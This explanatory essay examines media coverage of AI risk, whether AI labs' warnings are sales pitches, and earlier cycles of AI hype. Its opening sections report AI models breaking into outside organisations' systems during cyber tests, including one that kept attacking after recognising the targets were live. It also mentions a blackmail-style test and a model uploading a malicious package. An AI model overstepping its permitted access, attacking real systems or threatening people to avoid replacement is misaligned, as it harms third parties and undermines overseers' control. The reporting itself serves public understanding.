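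Nine days later Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models, which it had found by checking its records after OpenAI's announcement. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access on in tests that the models' instructions described as simulations. The models had therefore not escaped from anything. They broke into the three organisations through ordinary weaknesses, and two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. It later wrote that these tests lacked the safeguards that come with its public products, including filters for cyber misuse.

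A headline about "Claude" leaves out the most informative detail, which is that the three incidents involved three different models that responded differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but dismissed them, partly because the computer's date was in 2026, which it took as proof of a simulation. The third and newest, an unreleased test model, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Of the three, Opus 4.7 gives the most reason to worry about misalignment, because it continued despite knowing that the systems were real.

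The CBS News headline *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* quoted the company and included "during testing", which is about as much context as a headline can give.

The scale of the problem was harder to convey. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company might well prefer that figure to "three organisations", but it is the wrong one for judging how the models behave, because most runs presumably never gave a model a route to a real system. A better measure would be how often models attacked when they could. Anthropic later tried to get closer to this by recreating the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Two newer models did harmful things substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". They did so only after stating, correctly,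 that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Meta's case came next, in early August. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that the company blamed an error by its evaluation partner for the model's internet access. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), a wire story run by ABC News, reported that the model "accessed the internet on its own" and described the incident as the latest in a series of AI models "going rogue". Those words fit OpenAI's models, which broke out, much better than Meta's. Once reporters have a pattern, they tend to describe a new case the way they described the first.

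Errors can also make the danger look smaller. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described the breach as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company. It was the third announcement of such access, but Anthropic's announcement alone had covered three break-ins, the earliest in April.

Headlines that summer reported that AI models from three companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. This was true and important, but the headlines didn't explain why each model could reach the internet, which matters a great deal for deciding what to fix. A company can use better checks to catch a connection that a partner has left on, but it is harder to stop a model that finds its own way onto the internet.

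### Do the news media exaggerate the danger overall?

Researchers who analyse large samples of articles have found that AI doom takes up a small part of the news. Four famous cases can't show what ordinary coverage is like, because they became famous for being dramatic.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 of them as reporting negative effects and sorted those effects into categories. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles, including 6.7% of those in North America and 9.0% of those in Europe. About half covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and bias. Environmental damage was the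 least common category, at 1.86%.

These percentages are easy to misquote because they are shares of only the 16,312 articles that reported harms. Existential risk accounts for about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the full sample. That category includes misalignment and loss of control that leads to war, as well as extinction.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The figure was 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained few of them.

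The study left out articles behind paywalls, and GPT-4o put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into a clearly wrong category. It counted a front-page story and a passing mention equally, so 7% of articles could have received much more than 7% of readers' attention. It ended almost two years before the summer of 2026, when stories about AI models breaking into other companies would probably have raised the share.

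A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analyzed 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in six countries, using a different list of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms. The agreement between the two studies is mildly reassuring, but they cover the same months and rely on the same AI model, so many of the same errors could affect both.

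In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had people read and code 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They found a cautious tone. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, while 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses. Complaints that AI had disappointed were more common than grand promises, which were rare.

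The study came out in January 2026, but its articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Reporting that "a 2026 study finds the press cautious about AI" would leave out context readers need, as headlines about the blackmail test did. Coverage surged after ChatGPT's release, and Vicsek and colleagues note that studies of this later period disagree about whether risks or benefits have dominated.

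In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. In a 2018 study of British media, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and focused on economics. Nielsen acknowledges plenty of sensationalist coverage of killer robots but does not think it is typical.

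The American study contains evidence of both a cautious tone and a reliance on industry. Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted in each article had a stake in the AI product it described, either as sellers or as researchers building it.

| Who the article quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
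| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

The gap is very large and fits Nielsen's argument, but it doesn't prove that the choice of source changes the tone. A reporter who sets out to write about a flawed product may look for critics from the start. The average tone was cautious partly because many reporters called somebody else. Some also supplied the criticism themselves, which explains most of the 21% in the first row.

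On this evidence, the press did not in general exaggerate the risk of extinction, at least until late 2024. When it was uncritical, it mostly exaggerated what AI could do for people. But none of these studies compared articles with the experiments behind them, which is necessary to measure exaggeration directly, because a newspaper that devoted only 3% of its AI coverage to doom could still get all of that 3% wrong.

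Reliance on industry sources may also have different effects now than in 2018, when a reporter who took AI companies at their word would have written cheerful stories about products. In September 2026, the same reporter would have written stories about human extinction, because people inside the companies were now warning of it. Most of what the public knew about the summer's break-ins also came from the companies' own posts. This was hard to avoid because only the companies had the full records, but it let them choose which details reporters had to work with.

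### Hype that begins in the research

In most of these cases, the strongest language came from the people and companies involved, not from journalists. Hamilton himself described a thought experiment as a simulation. OpenAI used the words "unprecedented" and "extreme lengths" in its July statement, and Anthropic subtitled its blackmail study "How LLMs could be insider threats". Companies can also create alarm through their actions, such as withholding a model because it is too dangerous, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2.

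Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that much AI hype starts with researchers. If a researcher writes that a model "understands language" because it scored well on a multiple-choice test, the claim goes beyond the result, and a journalist can spread the exaggeration by quoting the paper accurately.

Thais traces the habit to several causes. Researchers build and test systems in tidy conditions and then describe them as if they would work anywhere. They often report a system's predictions without saying how uncertain those predictions are, which scientists in other fields treat as essential. Private investment in AI was also 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and investors expect quick results, so researchers have reason to overstate how new their work is and play down safety concerns. In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a standard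 image-recognition test and used the result in its marketing.

One of her examples is less convincing. She criticises DeepMind's researchers for describing a Go-playing program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge", although humans had designed it and knew the rules of the game. But the program did play Go better than any person, so "superhuman" was accurate for that task. "Without human knowledge" meant that it had learned by playing against itself and had not studied human games. Both phrases were defensible in the paper but became misleading when people repeated them without mentioning Go, which the researchers could have foreseen.

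Thais is mainly concerned with exaggerated abilities, but the same wording can exaggerate danger. Words like "blackmail", "lied" and "scheming" describe what a model wrote, but they also suggest a person with motives. Researchers have few good alternatives. "The model produced text threatening to disclose an affair unless the recipient cancelled its replacement" is more exact than "the model blackmailed him", but too cumbersome to repeat throughout a 20-page paper. Reporting how often the behaviour occurred, and what happened when the set-up changed, does more to prevent misunderstanding than avoiding these words.

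A claim can also be hype when it is made and later come true. In 2024 Thais listed general reasoning among the abilities that people wrongly attributed to language models. Two years later that judgement looks much too harsh, even if the evidence in 2024 did not yet show that the models had this ability.

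## Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Much of the frightening language about the blackmail tests and the break-ins came from AI companies and their researchers, so it is fair to ask what they gain from it. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several critics said the answer was customers, investment and convenient regulation.

### The charge

Lee Vinsel originally used the term criti-hype to complain about critics, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that a social network can control people's minds confirms what the network tells its advertisers. That critic gains little and may not notice the mistake. The essays of autumn 2026 apply the idea to insiders who criticise their own product and may profit from doing so. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls their predictions self-promotion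 disguised as self-criticism.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they are also saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Marx (2026) similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories win press coverage and impress investors while the companies do environmental damage. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars. He argues that investors need a reason to pay that much, and that few products sound more powerful than one that could end civilisation.

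The joke is weak as an argument about what customers want. An office manager wants reliable software, and a warning that it might escape its developers' control is no reason to buy it. Serazio himself studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they seem to sell convenience, through themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

The argument about investors is stronger. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. That figure makes sense only if AI will soon be able to do a large part of the world's work, and most predictions of catastrophe assume the same thing. So when a worried scientist says that superintelligence is near, investors have a reason to expect higher revenue, whether or not the scientist meant to encourage them.

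Another worry is that warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. Such fixed costs are hardest on small companies.

The warnings could be a sales pitch even if the people making them are sincere. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

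### The reply

If talk of extinction were good for business, the most successful technology companies should do it often. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Obsolete published the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of those nine who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity.

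The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Apple's Tim Cook, when asked directly about extinction, talked about regulation instead. Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen about eightfold in the two years since ChatGPT's release, from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion, so Huang evidently didn't need to frighten people to attract investors.

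Lovely's survey is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry is coordinating a doomsday campaign. It is weaker evidence about the frontier labs, because Nvidia, Amazon and Apple sell different things from the labs. Nvidia sells chips to every lab and gains from any growth in AI, while Amazon and Apple had large profits from other businesses. A lab with no profits in its early years had to persuade people that what it might build later would matter enormously. The survey is also two years old, and Google's Pichai has since called the risk high.

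Warnings also hurt AI companies by giving politicians a reason to regulate, alarming potential customers and inviting ridicule. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei complains that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for talking about risks. The accusation of regulatory capture fits some companies better than others. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real American attempt at binding safety rules for AI.

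### Where the two accounts make different predictions

If the warnings are mainly a sales technique, people should start giving them once they have something to sell, be less worried in private, warn most when they are raising money, and stop when warning hurts their interests. If the fear is real, it should appear before they have anything to sell and persist in private, and they should keep warning despite some losses. People can be both frightened and ambitious, so a mixed record is likely, but some versions of each account fit the evidence poorly.

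Altman and Amodei can't have invented their fear of AI to sell a chatbot. Altman called superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity ten months before OpenAI existed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. But a sincere fear can still attract donors and recruits from the start. Jacobin points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI, which its founders presented as a safer rival to DeepMind.

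Evidence about private conversations is thin and mostly second-hand. An employee of one leading AI company, who claimed to have talked with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings", told Lovely that the concern was usually "quite genuine". Lovely also cites a book in which the reporter Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and asked him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. So at least one executive privately thought such warnings were bad for business.

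Company documents offer a better comparison, because outsiders have seen both the public and private versions of some of them. In the private versions, Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker, and the company expressed more doubt about how much AI had sped up its research. One might expect a company that used alarm as advertising to publish its most alarming evidence. A critic could reply that distant superintelligence makes a company look brilliant while poor monitoring makes it look careless, so the company has reason to advertise one and redact the other, and the documents can't rule that out.

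The timing of the autumn warnings is consistent with a sales pitch. Coxon posted on 8 September, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown a few days later. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October, and its shares were trading by late November. But Amodei said he spoke when he did because AI had begun over the summer to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was public and would have justified a warning even from a company with nothing to sell.

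The sales-pitch explanation fits earlier years less well. Lovely found that Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI approached profitability. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits that October, partly to shed his reputation as a doomer. The founders began warning of catastrophe again in 2026, when their companies were worth far more. Fundraising doesn't explain that return, even if they had needed fear to raise their first money and dropped it once investors came anyway. AI companies also raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a deal, so a proper test would have to count the deals that no warning preceded.

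People's actions when caution is expensive are more informative than their warnings. Two companies have held back a model, saying it was too dangerous to release, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet trained.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. It published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

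OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nothing terrible followed, and anyone could soon use models that wrote much better than GPT-2.

The episode has become the standard example of safety warnings serving as publicity. Crawford, a blogger who compares it with Mythos, accepts that OpenAI may have had real safety concerns but is certain that the announcement produced hype. The timing supports suspicion, since OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

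GPT-2's harmless release discredits OpenAI's warning less than it seems to. OpenAI had said that the model might be misused, that it wasn't sure, and that it wanted time to find out. Nine months later it had an answer and released the model. This would have been reasonable even if nobody had expected much danger, though the public mostly remembers that a company called its own product too dangerous. OpenAI had no plans to sell GPT-2, so it gave up little by waiting, and withholding the model brought it a great deal of attention. The decision is therefore almost no evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere.

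### Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic had more to lose when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, because it sells access to its models. The company said it would not release Mythos generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 150. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's card ran to 244 pages and was the first that Anthropic had published without putting the model on sale.

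Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and security, told Mashable that the announcement's "purposely vague language" hid the evidence for its claims, and asked whether Anthropic was trying to attract more investment. Keeping the model private also let Anthropic present itself as a public benefactor while independent experts couldn't check what it said. Some of the vagueness was justified, since publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and Anthropic promised more data as the repairs were made. But the company also chose which organisations could test the model.

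Others thought the numbers were less dramatic than the announcement. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and calls this solid incremental progress. Mythos also failed about half as many tasks, 16.9% instead of 33.4%, which sounds like a larger improvement. Neither comparison shows whether the tasks Mythos newly solved were the ones that matter to a criminal.

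In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", though he acknowledged that he hadn't been able to try it. He also credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing, and who concluded that governments therefore needed to oversee releases. This is a sensible solution, because a regulator with access to the model could test it without having to judge whether its makers were sincere.

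The technology didn't stay fully restricted for long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes as a version of the Mythos technology with guardrails against hacking. Mythos itself stayed restricted. Then someone found a way round the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on 1 July that both models had returned, with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

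Mythos's record therefore supports the original warning more than GPT-2's did. A government took the danger seriously enough to intervene, and the intervention hurt the company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. But the government may have overreacted, and the models in those tests got into other organisations through ordinary weaknesses. The record shows that the technology was worth guarding, but not how bad an unguarded release in April would have been, because Anthropic didn't make one.

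Mythos is also a more informative test of motive than GPT-2. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. In return it got worldwide attention and close contact with many large organisations, some of them likely customers. A company might have accepted that trade either for purely commercial reasons or out of fear.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic kept its current products on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving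 more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

Economists call an action a costly signal when someone who was only pretending would lose too much by taking it. A speech about extinction is a poor signal because an insincere person could easily give one. Giving up part of a lead over competitors could be a good one, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

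In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. It amounts to about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

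Lifland's figure measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company can give up a lot for something that helps very little, so the figure doesn't show that the sacrifice was fake. His estimate is a serious criticism of the delay as a safety measure, but much weaker evidence about whether Amodei means what he says.

Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's commitments. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's median estimate was that keeping this up while AI increasingly automated its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). They used the AI Futures Project's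 own model, so the two results aren't independent. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, thought the offer so inadequate it nearly left him speechless (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the wait Anthropic committed to on its own.

Investors didn't treat any of this as costly to Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading proves little, and other news may have contributed, but a signal that raises a company's share price is not obviously costly to that company.

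Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check. Until someone does, the transfer of staff is probably a better sign of sincerity than the delay, since a company that only wanted headlines could have announced the delay without moving its engineers.

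None of these actions shows that safety generally comes ahead of the business. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

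### Sincerity, benefit and truth

People who argue about whether the warnings are a sales pitch are often answering different questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true. Critics give different combinations of answers.

| Writer | Do the speakers mean it? | Do they gain from it? | Is the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour in Jacobin | Coxon and Hubinger do | Yes | No, because language models have no goals of their own |
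| Serazio | Doesn't need to decide | Yes | It can be |
| Karpf | Amodei does, Altman and Musk don't | Yes | Agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely |
| Jones | Treats the warnings as self-promotion | Yes | Sees no evidence for the extinction forecasts but takes AI-built bioweapons seriously |
| Lovely in Obsolete | Many do | Perhaps once, but they no longer need to | Thinks nobody can yet reliably control a superintelligence |

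Many people doubt the speakers' sincerity because the speakers keep building the thing they say they fear. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why someone might fear AI and still build it. Suppose Amodei thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. If he also thinks that others will continue whatever he does, then by his estimates stopping would make disaster more likely. The reasoning is valid, but it is also convenient, because any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. Seymour makes much the same point when he writes that "the risk is the justification". That convenience doesn't show that the speakers are insincere, since a person can sincerely believe something partly because it allows them to carry on.

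Only one of Seymour's arguments, the one about goals, bears on whether the warnings are true. He compares a language model to a thermostat, and argues that researchers first describe its regular behaviour as a "goal" and then treat that goal as a force that could produce new ones, such as self-preservation. This is a fair warning about language, but a system can do harm without having goals, just as a badly set thermostat can overheat a house. Hugging Face had to deal with OpenAI's agents whether or not they had goals. Seymour's argument is more relevant to the later steps towards extinction, where a system would have to keep pursuing an aim against human resistance for a long time.

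In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the prediction that people might be extinct by 2030, but he defended Coxon against attacks on his character and thought Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed.

A speaker's interests should matter more when nobody else can check the claim. Readers can examine an argument about superintelligence, and Bengio, who has no AI company to promote, finds such arguments convincing. When Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, most people had only the word of the company and of partners it had chosen, so Khlaaf was right to ask what Anthropic stood to gain.

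## How have earlier waves of AI hype and disappointment run?

AI went through several rounds of excitement and disappointment before any frontier lab could sell shares. During the periods of disappointment, known as AI winters, funders lost patience and many researchers moved to other work. Sceptics cite these winters as a reason to discount both hopeful and fearful talk of superintelligence.

### How a promise becomes a debt

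Sociologists who study expectations are more interested in how a forecast affects what people do now than in whether it comes true. A new technology has few results and no customers, so its supporters promote what it could do in the future. Nerlich (2017) quotes one of the field's founding articles, which argues that expectations attract "necessary allies", such as investors and regulators, and create "mutually binding obligations". Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promoters have to make the technology credible and make it look like the answer to an important social problem.

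Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. A team that wins money by promising a translation machine then has to deliver one. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes the cycle that follows. The promise protects the team for a while, but eventually the team has to show results. These can fall far short of the promise if they persuade someone to fund another round. Otherwise money and attention go elsewhere, and usually nobody has to answer for the promise. Failed expectations have sometimes hurt the credibility of whole professions and industries, according to *A Sociology of Expectations*.

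Audétat argues that journalists are not the only ones who exaggerate. He cites Ulrike Felt's study of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. Although an important discovery had come from a Zurich laboratory, the Swiss press concentrated on technical details, while the American press promoted technological dreams. American universities felt a greater need for public support, and physicists short of money hoped publicity would help them get funding.

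The theory is better at explaining a backlash afterwards than at predicting one. Audétat acknowledges that some fields keep their funding for years without delivering, and that others lose it even after delivering.

### Gartner's chart

Linden and Fenn write in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people react the same way to any technology.

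They then list many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. Other technologies die early, are absorbed into other products or stay in the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they count AI, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. These exceptions make it hard to think of a history that would prove the chart wrong.

*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the hype cycle curve in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with the company's reports. *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (Bareis, 2026) notes that critics have called the hype cycle chart a "folk theory" with no empirical basis.

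Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by agreement among themselves, not by measurement, and some have described the process as haggling. Clients and investors then act on the result, so the chart may help to produce the pattern it describes. Audétat counts Gartner as a participant in the market for promises, and Pollock and Williams argue in *After Hype* that hype has become part of the infrastructure of the digital economy. The chart is a fair reminder that excitement often runs ahead of results, but it isn't evidence that a crash is due.

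### From the perceptron to the Lighthill report, 1958–1973

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The perceptron, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Today's language models are distant descendants of it. Nobody had built the machine yet, so a $2 million IBM computer simulated it. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials.

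*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online history of AI, attributes these words to Rosenblatt himself. But according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), he said that such perceptrons would be possible "in principle", and the headlines dropped the qualification.

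Rosenblatt, the Navy office that funded him and the press all inflated the hype about the perceptron. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he himself wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding of the project, said years afterwards that his office had welcomed the publicity because it led to more support.

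The correction came from Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences for years, and his colleague Seymour Papert. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple versions of Rosenblatt's machine could not perform certain tasks. The mathematics was sound, but Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and to believing that neural networks were wasting research money. Neural networks fell so far out of favour that Bernard Widrow of Stanford renamed his "adaptive linear neuron" the "adaptive linear element". In hindsight the correction went too far, because most of the field turned away from the approach that eventually produced ChatGPT.

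Minsky's side of the field, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, made promises at least as large. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, a leader of this approach, predicting in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Both forecasts came from Simon himself rather than from press exaggeration.

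The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful but no more accurate. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. He stated his uncertainty, but his range was far too narrow.

By then funders were asking for results. In 1966 the ALPAC report led to cuts in American funding for machine translation. A British research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and in 1973 he concluded that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Britain then cut its support. Unlike Rosenblatt's critics, who had been competitors, Lighthill was an outsider advising funders.

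### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

Companies revived the field in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check customers' orders and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Many of the inflated claims in this wave came from vendors, governments, and researchers who had started companies.

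Some experts tried to correct the claims before the technology failed. At the 1984 meeting of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both lived through the field's downturn in the 1970s, warned business people that enthusiasm for AI was out of control. They described a chain reaction, similar to nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped.

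The warning was right but made little difference. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up with them. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. But Linden and Fenn list them among the 1980s AI technologies that survived in niches, so they were disappointing only compared with the original promises.

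### From ChatGPT to the revival of early 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February it had 100 million users. Bareis studied how six companies presented their chatbots, what prominent technology figures said about them, and how *The New York Times* covered them until August 2024. He blames all three for the hype. The companies presented systems that predict text as if they were sources of knowledge, and the newspaper portrayed a battle between technology giants and gave their chief executives a platform. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said AI would approach human reasoning the following year rather than around 2050, as previously thought. Scientists criticised her for spreading hype.

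Bareis is convincing about who spread the excitement but less convincing about whether it was exaggerated. His definition of hype includes implausibility, but he spends little time testing whether particular forecasts were implausible. He advises against arguing with promoters about plausibility because any reply gives them the attention they want, which is poor advice if some of them might be right. Lewis and colleagues cite a similar finding, that leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands did not fundamentally question the assumption that AI would change society. That assumption has held up rather well, although reporters should question the assumptions they encounter.

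In 2025 people began to talk of a plateau in AI. An early 2026 opinion piece in UnHerd that was hostile to the AI safety movement lists the reasons. An MIT study had found that 95% of companies' pilot projects brought no positive return, and only 3.3% of Microsoft's free users were becoming paying customers. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a leap, and the piece concluded that building larger models no longer guaranteed better ones.

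Only the complaint about GPT-5 concerned what models could do. The other two were about money, and a business can easily fail to profit from an improving tool, particularly if its staff haven't yet learned to use it. Businesses and journalists were correcting promoters' claims about quick profits, but many people took this to mean that the technology had stopped improving.

The slump in confidence lasted months, whereas the earlier winters had lasted years. Early in 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's post "Something Big is Happening" drew 70 million views. The same week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew 13 million views. UnHerd suspected that the revival was partly manufactured. It reported that AI companies were paying influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet calling the mood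 a "mass psychosis".

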